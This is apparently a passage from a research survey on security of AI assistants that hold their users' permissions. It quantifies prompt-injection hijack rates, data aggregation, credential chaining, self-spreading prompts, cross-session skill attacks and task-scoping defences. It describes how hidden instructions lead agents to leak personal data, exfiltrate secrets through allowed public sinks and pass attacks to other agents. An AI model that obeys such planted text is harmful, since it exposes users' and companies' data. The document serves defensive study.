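Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, states the aggregation problem for agents in general terms. An agent has permission to access resources d₁, d₂ and so on up to dⱼ, and combines them into a result:

*f(d₁, d₂, …, dⱼ) → r*

The problem is to decide whether the person who made the request may have r. Permission for each resource is not enough to decide this. In the salary example, f is subtraction, and r is a salary that neither manager may see.

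Three features of agents make the decision harder than it was for databases. The function f is a neural network, and nobody has a formal description of what it computes. The agent may discover resources as it works, so its inputs are not known in advance. The person asking may never learn which resources contributed to the answer. Tallam considers the problem unsolved in general and asks for narrower measures, such as a record of which resources went into a result and rules about which combinations a person may receive. Somebody must still decide which combinations are sensitive. Ashby and colleagues found this difficult for a list of army units, where nobody could easily say how many entries someone might see before the collection became secret.

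Tallam's formula assumes that one workflow accesses all the resources and returns the combined result, r, to a user. An attacker who harvests data from many users collects d₁ from one session and d₂ from another, then computes r on a machine outside the company's system. A rule that checks combined results before the system returns them therefore never applies to r.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, uses "inference" for a fact that somebody can deduce from a single release and "composition" for a fact that emerges only from two or more. Of the mechanisms it reviews, only information-flow control, which follows data as it moves, covers both composition and inference across sessions. Against harvesting, such a system could refuse to send either of two totals outside the company, without needing to recognise that together they reveal a salary.

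The older research also fits harvesting imperfectly in two other ways. It is mainly concerned with insiders, authorised users who can access some of the data, and Ashby and colleagues stress that the leak happens without anyone breaking through a security mechanism. A harvester is an outsider who has already taken over several agents. The research they review also deals with people who lack clearance for classified information. It leaves out "need-to-know" rules, which restrict trusted people who do not need the data for their work. Most limits on what one employee can see and another cannot are need-to-know rules.

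Database researchers could also assume that one system answered all the questions, but even then it was difficult to track what somebody had learned. In a workshop paper in *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (Burns 1993), Sushil Jajodia considers keeping a history of each user's queries and checking every new one against it. Jajodia warns that this may be too cumbersome in practice and detects only a few kinds of inference. The biggest difficulty is that nobody can determine precisely what a user "knows", since people also learn things outside the database. *Enhancing the Controlled Disclosure of Sensitive Information* (Marks, Motro and Jajodia 1996) proposed recording what the database had already disclosed and stopping at a preset limit. With agents, one total may come from a mailbox and the other from a personnel system, and each has its own log.

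Attackers probably also need inference less often with agents than with statistical databases. A statistical database never shows individual records, so an attacker has to calculate them, but agents usually work with the records themselves. An attacker who hijacks a payroll officer's assistant can take the whole salary file without subtracting one total from another. With 1,000 employees under attack, the chance of hijacking at least one of ten payroll officers' assistants is 9.6%, compared with 0.01% for getting two totals from two particular managers' assistants. Inference adds most when many people can see figures derived from the original records but very few people, or no agents, can open the records themselves.

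### Passwords and keys in a user's files

An account's reach includes what its permissions let it open directly and everything someone could open using passwords and keys found in it. An employee's mail, for example, may contain the password for a test server, a colleague's login for a supplier's website or a key that lets a program query a database.

Reach is a closure, meaning the result of applying one rule until it adds nothing new:

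- R₀ is everything the user's own account can open.
- Rᵢ₊₁ is Rᵢ together with everything that the passwords and keys in Rᵢ can open.
- The reach is the set at which another round makes no difference.

The process always ends because the systems contain a finite number of keys. Brewer and Nash trace information flow the same way. They list every pair of files between which one person could carry information, then follow chains of these pairs to find everywhere the information could end up.

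Consider a support worker whose permissions cover a mailbox and a team folder:

1. A message in the mailbox contains the password for a test server. The support worker has never used it, but the server accepts it.
2. A configuration file on the test server contains a key to the customer database.
3. The customer database contains access tokens that 40 client companies issued so that the support team's software could read their calendars. Each token opens a calendar at another company.

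The support worker's permissions cover two things, but they also give indirect access to a server, a database and the calendars of 40 outside organisations. Each system checked the credential it received, and each credential was valid. User scoping also worked correctly, because the agent opened only a mailbox that its user may open. The later steps do not require an agent, because the attacker can take the password from the first message and continue from another computer.

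An agent with a browser or a command line may also be able to continue the attack by itself. Chhabra and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by the security company Symantec in which OpenAI's Operator, a browsing agent, harvested personal data and automated credential stuffing, an attack that tries stolen passwords on other services. The experiment shows that an agent can do this work, but not how often ordinary mailboxes contain passwords that still work.

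An attacker's actual reach is smaller than the closure if some keys have expired, work only from inside the company's network or need a second proof of identity. Companies can use such measures to reduce this reach without changing anybody's permissions.

Found credentials can also raise k in the leak formula. For the customer database, k is the number of employees whose reach includes it, which may be much larger than the number with permission to open it. Suppose that hijacks are independent, p is 1%, and the same two administrators are the only people with permission in each of three cases. If nobody else has the key, the database leaks with probability 2%. If 18 other employees have a copy of the key somewhere in their mail, k is 20 and the probability is 18%. If somebody once posted the key on a page that all 1,000 employees can read, the probability is over 99.9%.

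Each key so far has worked alone, but some things need two keys, so two accounts together can reach more than the accounts reach separately. For example, one employee's mailbox may contain an encrypted archive and another's may contain its passphrase. An attacker needs both mailboxes to read the archive. The probability of getting both is the same as for the two salary totals, 0.01% if hijacks are independent and 1% if the assistants are all hijacked together.

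### How much user scoping reduces the loss

Compared with a shared account, user scoping divides the average loss by A/p, where A is the chance that at least one of the 1,000 hijack attempts succeeds and p is the chance that any given one does. A company loses 1,000 × A mailboxes on average with a shared account and 1,000 × p with user scoping. With p at 1%, user scoping divides the loss by about 100 if the attempts are independent, 10 if one text in ten works, and 1 if all the attempts succeed or fail together.

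A factor of 1 means no reduction. If one text hijacks every assistant, the attacker gets every mailbox whether the company uses one shared account or 1,000 separate accounts. User scoping still helps when the attacker can reach only a few employees. A message to one person can expose one mailbox instead of 1,000, however reliably the text works.

For inference, the reduction can be larger, because with a shared account, a single hijack exposes both salary totals. With one manager for each total and independent hijacks, user scoping lowers the chance that an attacker gets both from over 99.9% to 0.01%, a factor of about 10,000. This factor also falls to 1 when the assistants are all hijacked together. It shrinks as more people gain access to the totals, to about 2.5 with 100 people for each.

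User scoping protects least against found credentials, because it limits where an attacker starts but has no effect on the steps that follow. Suppose ten of the 1,000 employees have an old message containing an administrator's password that opens every mailbox. If hijacks are independent, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of getting at least one of those messages and then taking everything. The average loss rises from 10 mailboxes to about 105, and the advantage over a shared account falls from a factor of 100 to a little under 10. Changing that one password would bring the average back to 10 mailboxes, with no change to the agents or their permissions.

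## Experiments on agents that hold only their user's permissions

The calculations above assumed a value for p, the chance that a hidden text hijacks one assistant. AI companies now publish measurements of something close to p. Most of these measure how often an attacker succeeds against one agent within a fixed number of attempts. That is related to what an attacker with thousands of targets could expect, but it isn't the same.

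### How often hijacks succeed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test with 1,810 attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) Arena, a red-teaming competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The attacks try to make agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer take harmful actions, such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. The attacker gets up to 15 attempts per scenario and succeeds if any of them works.

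Anthropic used a different set of Gray Swan attacks with the same number of attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's February 2026 figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen.

| Model | Test | Attempts | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, OpenAI's set | 15 | 27.0% |
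| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, OpenAI's set | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, Anthropic's set | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, Anthropic's set | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

The table shows that each company's newer model resists attacks far better than its predecessor. It doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 is harder to hijack than GPT-6 Astra, because the two Gray Swan sets differ. In a separate test of 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded, although a true success rate of about 2% could still produce that result. Anthropic has since released newer models, including the one in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so these figures describe mid-to-late 2026 and will date quickly.

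These results cover 15 attempts, while p covers only one. In any scenario, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is at least the chance of success in a single attempt, and at most 15 times that chance. On average, then, a single attempt works between 0.6% and 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, and between 0.13% and 2% of the time against Claude Opus 5. The 1% in the earlier examples falls inside both ranges, for attacks of the kind that Gray Swan collected.

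If every attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative success rate would reach 78.6% after about eight attempts, but it took 200. Most likely, attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others, so repeating an attack in a resistant scenario gained little. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. Chance seems to matter less than the combination of text, task and surroundings. That fits the correlated cases in the previous section better than the independent one, but only loosely, because the repeated attempts had the same target. These attempts don't show whether a text that hijacks one employee's assistant also hijacks a colleague's.

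OpenAI's test reports a rate per query, which is closer to p. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. OpenAI generates these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train the model, so attacks from other sources might succeed more often. Even at a 0.21% success rate, sending one message to each of 1,000 employees would hijack about two assistants on average.

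In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that handles a customer's account at a fictitious bank. The bank is part of AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks for testing the security of agents. They planted a message in the data the assistant reads, asking it to email the customer's details to an outsider, and tried four versions of the message on each of 16 tasks with six models. Most models leaked something in about 20% of cases, and Llama 4 did so in 40%. In a larger set of 48 tasks, the average was about 15%. The technique was simple and well known. The attacker had to address the model and the customer by name, but anyone sending a mass mailing can fill in those names.

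A leak of any sensitive item counted as a success, so a street address scored the same as a full set of account details. The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of data. When the message asked for personal details but no password, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 93% of the time. When it asked only for the password, every model except Llama 4 refused every time. Some models that refused to give the password alone revealed it when the message also asked for two other details.

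The refusals matter because an attacker needs a password to get from a mailbox to a server, and from there to a customer database. A model that sends the rest of a mailbox but withholds passwords stops the attack from spreading this way. However, Alizadeh and colleagues tested models from 2023 to 2025. The data in their experiment was also limited to what the assistant came across while doing the customer's task, so the experiment doesn't measure how much more a hijacked assistant could fetch.

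### Leaks that break no permission

An agent can also leak data without gaining access to anything new. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models a customer profile with an age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked them to prepare a neutral product offer by filling in the arguments of a tool call. The models were allowed to read the profile, and the tool was the right one for the job. The researchers held a rule that none of the four details should go into the call. In most sessions, the model also read a memo in which a simulated attacker claimed that the details were required for compliance or for a product launch.

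The experiment tested five models at every combination of six levels of pressure and four levels of privacy instruction, for a total of 120 calls. A session counted as a leak if at least one of the four details appeared in the arguments.

| Privacy instruction the model could read | Sessions with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 of 30 (60.0%) |
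| Do not send these four details | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |
| The same, and this rule overrides any memo | 8 of 30 (26.7%) |

The strictest instruction more than halved the leaks, but its effect varied widely by model. Both DeepSeek models stopped leaking, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in four of six sessions, the same as with no instruction. Sessions that leaked usually revealed most of the profile, an average of 3.25 of its four details. This is one of the few experiments that measure how much a session leaks as well as whether it leaks.

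The percentages are rough because each combination was tested in only one session. The 95% interval for the strictest instruction runs from 14% to 44%. A sixth of the sessions contained no memo, only empty fields to fill in with the details, so some of the leakage may be ordinary over-sharing that would happen without an attacker. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, but the researchers' software could not read ten of its 24 answers, and those were counted as no leak. Dong and colleagues captured the calls on their own machine and sent nothing, so they measured what models propose to send. In a real product, another part of the system might still block the call.

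A permission check on the profile would not have changed the outcome. The memo also suits harvesting because it mentions no individual. The same compliance checklist, in a folder that a whole sales department uses, would work on each salesperson's customers without rewording.

OpenAI ran a related test that used confusing tasks instead of a planted memo. The tasks involved ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, though each had a safe solution. GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed data it should not have in 14.1% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in 4.3%. Adding a policy that told the model when to stop and ask the user reduced Sol's rate to 8.8% but did not lower Astra's, which was 4.5%. A written rule also helped one model considerably and another not at all in the profile experiment.

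*OMNI-LEAK* (2026) tests a larger system, in which an orchestrator agent divides a request among other agents. Hidden instructions led the agents to leak sensitive data even though the database had access controls. Models whose developers put more emphasis on safety appeared less vulnerable. *OMNI-LEAK* warns that a low attack success rate can be misleading, because a rate of one in 500 could produce a leak within five days at a company of 100 people. That fits one exposed request per employee per day, which makes 500 requests in five days, with one expected leak and a 63% chance of at least one.

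This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a figure for a whole company, but it is extrapolated from a rate per request. It also covers only the time up to the first leak. If nobody noticed, the same rate would give about 50 leaks in a working year. How much data the attacker had by then would depend on whether the leaks came from 50 different people or repeated the same few files.

### Reaching another user's data

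Google's Agent Payments Protocol lets agents shop for people and uses digital signatures to prove that the customer approved each purchase. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) used it to build a shop with four Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, one of which managed every customer's payment details. The attacker was an ordinary customer who typed requests in another customer's name. The system gave the attacker data from the other account in 2 of 10 trials, and the attack partly succeeded in 3 more.

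With ten trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The cause is clearer. In a representative failure, the system accepted the identity that the customer had typed and fetched the data without checking it again. The model decided whose data to fetch. User scoping prevents this kind of escalation because a token for the customer who signed in would not have opened the other account. The experiment is therefore good evidence for user scoping, since it shows what happens across accounts without it.

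A second attack by Debi and colleagues is more informative about user-scoped agents. A dishonest merchant hid instructions in a product's description, and the shopping agent ranked that product first in 10 out of 10 trials, compared with none out of 10 without the hidden text. Six of the ten rankings plainly contradicted the customer's request. Every shopper's agent reads the same catalogue, so one hidden text would reach all of them. The 10 in 10 rate is only limited evidence for the all-or-nothing case, however, because Debi and colleagues repeated a single request for basketball shoes. Ten different shoppers with ten different requests would have tested correlation better. A ranking is also easier to influence than a transfer of data.

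### Attacks that travel from agent to agent

Limiting an assistant to its user's permissions helps most against an attacker who can reach only a few employees. A self-spreading prompt weakens that protection because each hijacked assistant passes the attack on to the next person. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated such a prompt, which they named Morris II, in a laboratory. Hidden instructions in an email made the recipient's assistant copy those instructions, along with personal data from the mailbox, into the messages it wrote. The next recipient's assistant then did the same. The researchers had built the mail assistants themselves, on models that are now several generations old.

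Each step stays within the user's permissions, because every employee may write to colleagues. If a hijacked assistant writes to m others and each follows the instructions with probability p, it causes m × p new hijacks on average. The attack grows while that number is above 1 and dies out below it. If p is the 0.21% from OpenAI's own test, an assistant would have to write to more than 476 others for the attack to grow. A message to a company-wide list would reach that many, but ordinary correspondence would not.

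A more recent test suggests that this can change quickly between models. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and let them find a simulated message board, where messages encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. If email worked as well as the board did on GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of hijacked agents would grow if each one emailed two others. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% reflects a bad case. OpenAI also didn't test whether agents would pass the instructions on.

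An attack can also persist in files from one session to the next. A skill is a package of instructions and code that teaches an agent a kind of task, and many skills come from third parties. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that use two skills supplied by the attacker. In their main example, the user first asks for a summary of customer support records. The first skill leads the agent to save the summary with a note that another copy must be uploaded later. No data leaks in this session. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the user asks the agent to submit the summary to the company's support portal. The second skill leads the agent to follow the note and send a copy to the attacker as well.

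Liao and colleagues built 270 such cases from 30 business scenarios and ran them on seven models. They checked what simulated outside services had received instead of relying on the agents' reports. The agents achieved the attacker's goal in 46.7% to 77.4% of cases, depending on the model. Counting only cases where the saved file carried the attack as planned, the range was 35.6% to 61.1%. In just over half of all runs, the agent achieved the attacker's goal and also finished the user's task, which would leave the user little reason to look further.

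These rates are far above the ones in the system cards, but this attacker starts from a much stronger position. Installing a skill is closer to installing a program than to receiving an email, and here the victim has installed two from the same source. Both sessions also belong to one user, who works in one folder. If the folder belonged to a team, a colleague's agent might open the file in the second session, and the attack would cross from one person's permissions to another's. Liao and colleagues did not test this, but it would take a small change to their set-up, since the second session already starts with nothing but the files.

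### Combining permitted pieces

Several experiments test whether agents combine permitted pieces of information into something forbidden, as in the salary example, but each experiment gives all the pieces to one system.

*Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (2026) describes an attack that uses a single request in ordinary business language, with no hidden text. An orchestrator splits the request into steps that each look harmless, but the plan as a whole breaks the company's security policy. This happened in 10 of the 14 scenarios tested (71%), which were drawn from finance, security and personnel work. Every individual step passed six kinds of automated check. Tallam lists four ways the plans went wrong: they covered far more records than necessary, sent data out quietly, set up a trigger for later, or brought together details that identify people.

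A sample of 14 leaves a wide range of uncertainty, from about 45% to 88%, and the result concerns plans, which can be stopped before anyone carries them out. The study also proves, independently of the sample, that no improvement to a check on single steps can close the gap. The intuition is that the same step also occurs in harmless plans, so a check that considers only that step must give the same answer in both cases. Gallo's proof about permissions, in the section on the confused deputy, has a similar structure. With harvesting, checks on whole plans face the same difficulty, because each hijacked assistant has its own plan, and a plan to fetch one departmental total may be harmless even when considered as a whole.

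*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) describes a related failure, in which each agent's action complies with everything that agent knows but breaks a rule known only elsewhere in the system. The paper adds that such breaches are hard to trace because agents reword information. Suppose a confidentiality agreement covers a bug fix for "Project Titan", and one agent summarises the fix as "recent stability improvements". The next agent cannot tell that the agreement covers this phrase, and a filter that searches outgoing text for confidential terms would miss it.

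Agents that analyse databases most resemble the systems that Denning and colleagues studied in the 1970s. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested 14 attack techniques on six of these agents, including the commercial services Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery, and found substantial weaknesses across current systems. One of the eight vulnerabilities they identify is the old problem of permitted queries that together disclose a secret. An agent makes this easier to exploit because it chooses its own follow-up queries and combines the answers, so nobody has to work out the arithmetic. They also point out that security rules may become less effective as a session grows longer and intermediate results accumulate, so the agent may do late in a session what it would have refused at the start.

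The study's attackers include outsiders who supply data to the company. Such an outsider plants the attack in the data and waits for a well-meaning employee to ask an ordinary question. Many analysts may query the same table, so one planted row could reach many sessions, each with its own analyst's permissions. The study measures how far an attack spreads within a system, which it calls the "blast radius", but its unit of analysis is the agent, not the group of people who use it.

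### Identifying people from weak clues

After an attacker has collected pieces of information from many accounts, someone still has to fit them together, which used to take expertise and patience. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested how well agents do this, starting with a famous case. In 2008, two researchers showed they could identify people in anonymous film ratings that Netflix had released by comparing them with a few ratings they knew from elsewhere.

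Ko and colleagues repeated the exercise with pools of 1,000 anonymous users. For each target, the agent received a few of that person's ratings, with half altered by one star and the dates shifted by up to three weeks. Given only two ratings, an agent running GPT-5 picked the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The method from 2008 achieved 56.0%, or 60.2% when it allowed for larger date errors. An agent running Claude 4.5 achieved 53.3%, with wide variation between repetitions, so only the GPT-5 agent outperformed the 2008 method at two ratings. With eight ratings, all the methods identified at least 97% of targets.

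More importantly, the agents took less effort to set up. They received a few sentences of instructions, whereas the older method needed hand-built scoring rules and tuning. In a second test, an agent with web access read anonymous search histories that AOL had published in 2006. It identified 10 of 40 people, and the researchers confirmed each identification from public sources. They had chosen histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or unusual interests, so the success rate for average people would be lower than a quarter.

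A third test used invented data in which one person appeared in both an anonymous file and a named one. When Ko and colleagues asked for an ordinary analysis and didn't mention identities, Claude 4.5 still linked the two in 16 of 20 cases. When they asked for the person's identity, GPT-5 found it in 19 of 20. An instruction to respect privacy suppressed the linking but made the agents worse at the analysis. It would not restrain a harvester, who runs the analysis on their own machine with whatever model and instructions they like.

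For the salary totals, this means an attacker doesn't need to know in advance which two reports belong together. They can give an agent everything the hijacked assistants sent and ask what follows from it. These experiments test that last stage well, but because they start with the pieces already in one place, they don't measure how many separate accounts an attacker could collect them from.

### The missing experiment

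None of these experiments collects data by attacking many users whose agents each hold only that user's permissions. Some attack one user's agent many times, others attack a system that serves everyone, and the studies of combining data provide the pieces instead of stealing them. The measured rates are therefore fairly good evidence about a single session, but estimates for all sessions together still rely on calculation.

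Researchers could run the missing test with existing technology. They could create 1,000 simulated employees, each with a mailbox, a token that opens only that mailbox, and their own request for an assistant. Some files would be open to one employee, some to a team and some to everyone. The researchers would send the same text to all 1,000 assistants and record which mailboxes and files the assistants exposed, and what else someone could infer from them. They would then repeat the test with other texts.

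Such a test should report the chance that one text hijacks the assistants of two randomly chosen employees, as well as the average success rate. The first number is more useful because the average doesn't show how strongly the hijacks are linked. In the three cases from the previous section, the chance of hijacking both assistants is 0.01% when hijacks are independent, 0.1% when one text in ten works, and 1% when a text hijacks either every assistant or none.

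The number of texts tested matters as much as the number of employees. If all of a company's assistants respond alike and one text in 100 works, a trial with ten texts has a 90% chance of recording no hijack. Such a company would be the most likely to record no hijacks, even though it has the most to lose from a single campaign, because a text that works on one assistant works on all of them.

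## Experiments with limits narrower than the user's permissions

Under task scoping, a system works out from the user's request which operations, data and destinations the task needs, and software outside the model blocks everything else. An assistant asked to summarise the week's mail could open only messages from the past seven days and send its output only to the employee's screen. The poisoned invoice message might still cause the model to look for password resets and try to forward them, but the search would cover only one week and the forwarding would fail.

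Surapani and colleagues describe how such a limit can apply to the tools an agent can see, the steps at which it may use them, the arguments it passes, the amount of data it gets back, and the authority it hands to other agents. If a system limits only the tools, an agent whose task involves sending mail could write to any address.

### One hijacked request, two sets of permissions

Models behave differently from run to run, which makes it hard to compare broad and narrow permissions. If fewer harmful actions occur under the narrow ones, the model may have resisted the attack more often in those runs. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) avoided this problem by letting a model read the hostile text, recording its next request, and submitting that request under both sets of permissions.

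The test ran five small models through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In 6,374 valid decisions, the models chose an action outside the task 2,054 times. With broad permissions, 1,649 of those actions went through and the rest failed for other reasons. With task-scoped permissions, none went through, and the service never refused a request that the task allowed. Hagverdiyev wrote each task's permissions by hand, so the result shows that enforcement works when the permissions are right, but not that a system can work out the right permissions from a request.

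Task scoping therefore reduces what a hijacked session can lose but does not change p, the chance that a text hijacks an assistant. This matters most when one text hijacks every assistant, the case in which user scoping is no better than a shared account. Suppose 1,000 assistants were hijacked and each could send out only the mail its task let it open, one week of a ten-year mailbox. The attacker would get 1,000 weeks of mail, about two full mailboxes, instead of 1,000 mailboxes. Most old messages containing passwords would also be out of reach. However, an attacker who could repeat the attack every week would collect everybody's mail as it arrived.

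Widely shared files also become safer, because a file can leak only through sessions whose task needs it. If 1,000 employees are allowed to read a file but only 20 are using an assistant on a task that needs it, the chance of a leak falls from over 99.9% to 18%, assuming each assistant independently has a 1% chance of being hijacked.

### DelegateGuard, step by step

In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) present a system they built for tasks that one agent passes on to others. In their main example, a user asks an orchestrator agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator passes the formatting to a second agent. A clause hidden in the contract tells the agent reading it to send the restrictive terms to an outside web address before formatting.

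Before any agent starts, a trusted component called the adapter turns the user's request into a grant. The grant specifies its holder, a purpose, the labels of the data the holder may carry, the permitted operations and the permitted sinks. It also includes a depth, which limits further handovers, and records whether anyone has revoked it. Labels come from the connectors that supply the data. For example, a mail connector labels private threads. The prototype's adapter uses a fixed template for each kind of task and doesn't interpret free text.

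The orchestrator can then give the formatting agent a narrower grant:

| Part of the grant | Orchestrator | Formatting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise the contract | Format the summary |
| Labels | Confidential contract text | Confidential contract text |
| Operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit |
| Sinks | Reply to the user, internal systems | Reply to the user |
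| Depth | At least 1 | Less than the orchestrator's |

Whenever an agent proposes to move data, a monitor outside the model allows it only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The agent is the holder of the grant.
2. The action's purpose falls within the grant's purpose.
3. The grant includes the operation.
4. The grant includes every label on the data.
5. The grant includes the sink.
6. Nobody has revoked this grant or any grant it came from.

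The outside web address fails the fifth condition. The formatting agent cannot get around this by creating a helper with wider access, because the monitor also checks handovers. The helper's purpose must fall within the formatting agent's purpose, its labels, operations and sinks must be subsets of the formatting agent's, and its depth must be smaller. Gallo's proposal for preventing confused deputies similarly allows authority only to shrink along a chain.

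Revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it. If the user cancels the summary while the formatting agent is waiting in a queue, that agent can no longer send anything when its turn comes.

### What DelegateGuard stopped

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five kinds of office work: sorting email, scheduling, summarising contracts, reviewing code and updating customer records. Agents running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, exchanged messages freely and could try again after a refusal. Confidential data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs (84%) without the monitor and in 9 of 45 (20%) with it. The agents completed all 45 harmless tasks with the monitor in place.

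All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent's job is to post a comment that outsiders can read. Each kind of work had nine attacked runs, so every attack on code review succeeded and every other attack failed. The 20% therefore reflects the share of tasks in the test that had a public destination, not the chance that an attack beats the monitor. A company where half of all tasks had a public destination could have a much higher leak rate.

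A separate run with scripted agents compared DelegateGuard with simpler defences.

| Defence | Attacked runs with a leak | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| List of allowed destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Rules on which labels may reach which destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Output monitor | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

The output monitor blocked any message that contained the secret. It stopped every leak, but it also stopped most of the useful work, because a contract summary has to contain confidential text. Leaks were no more frequent with a plain list of allowed destinations than with DelegateGuard. In ten other tests, an agent tried either to act after the user had cancelled the task or to send the wrong data to an allowed destination. DelegateGuard's more elaborate grants blocked all ten attempts, and the list allowed them all.

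The protection also depends on the adapter. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside web address to the grants for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. The monitor worked as designed, but the grants now permitted those attacks. The other 15 failed only because they used grants that had already been revoked. Several other mistakes, such as leaving out the permission to transmit, blocked all the harmless tasks and let no attacks through. An administrator would notice these mistakes quickly but might not notice the extra address until an attacker used it.

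### Allowed destinations that outsiders can see

The code review leaks follow from a general result, which Tran-Truong and colleagues call Proposition 1. Suppose a monitor allows or blocks an action based on its holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants, without checking the content or amount of data. If outsiders can see an allowed sink, an agent can send secret content through it with the monitor's approval.

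The proof starts with a harmless message that the monitor allows through the sink, such as a review comment about a spelling mistake. If the message's text is replaced with the secret and nothing else changes, the monitor receives the same inputs as before, so it must allow this message too. Anyone who can see the sink can then read the secret.

The proof assumes that the secret message has the same labels as the harmless one. In the attack tests, the labels could match because agents declared the labels of the data they sent and could leave one out. If connectors attached the labels and the system preserved them through every rewording, the monitor could still block data that the task is not allowed to carry. The proposition would then apply only to data whose labels the grant includes. Code review would remain exposed because its agent is allowed to carry details of an unpublished vulnerability.

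Tran-Truong and colleagues tested three more kinds of work with visible destinations, and 36 of 84 attacks leaked data. When they treated all the legitimate destinations as internal, none did. They conclude that such destinations also need a check on content.

The proposition also allows for limits on volume, which the experiments did not test. Suppose each task may post one comment of up to 500 characters. A hijacked session could no longer publish a whole contract, but it could still publish a password. All the experiments follow one user's request at a time, but a limit per session doesn't restrict the total across sessions. Under the same limit, 1,000 hijacked sessions could publish 500,000 characters.

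### Tool permissions

Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), has a language model write a list of the tool calls and arguments allowed for each request. The list can change as the agent learns more. For example, if an email contains a to-do list that the user wants done, the agent may need tools that the user did not mention in the original request. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares each new list of permissions with the old one. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, but any addition needs approval.

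On AgentDojo, the simulated tasks that the bank experiment also used, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. The test used GPT-4o, now an old model, and automatically approved every addition. When a person reviewed the first list and every addition, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of changes were additions, so reviewing them would take little of a user's time.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works with the OAuth scopes that services already offer. It calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers the agent's plan, asks the user to approve any that are missing, and blocks calls outside them. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. It does not prevent further calls within an approved scope, so if a task needs permission to read mail, a hijacked agent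 can read all of it.

In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much unneeded access such systems leave open. For AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, they tested which of thousands of calls each system would allow, most of which the tasks did not need. They also checked, for each of the benchmark's attacks, whether the system would allow every call the attack required. No agent had to be hijacked, so the results measure exposure separately from p. In the rows for named systems, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the permissions or judged the calls.

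| System | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Attacks it would allow | Harmless tasks completed without it and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 87%, 65% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 88%, 88% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 86%, 51% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 92%, 89% |
| List of needed tools, any arguments | 35.5% | 99 of 609 | Not measured |

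The first three systems are too close to rank by the unneeded calls they allow, but they differ greatly in how many tasks they prevent. Auto mode, in which a model judges each call without a written policy for the task, clearly allows more unneeded calls. Even the strictest systems would allow some attacks. An attacker writing one text for many employees can look for an action allowed in most of their tasks, so the average across the benchmark's attacks may understate the risk.

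### Following the data

CaMeL uses information-flow control. A model that sees the user's request but no outside text first writes the whole plan as a program. The system runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call. Hidden text in a message cannot add a step, because the plan already exists when the system opens the message. CaMeL therefore reduces p itself for attacks that need a new step. Hidden text may still influence a value that the plan uses, such as an address taken from an email.

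The fixed plan makes CaMeL less useful when a task depends on what the agent finds along the way. FIDES, another information-flow system, lets the agent keep planning after it sees results, but it still relies on data being correctly labeled as trusted or untrusted.

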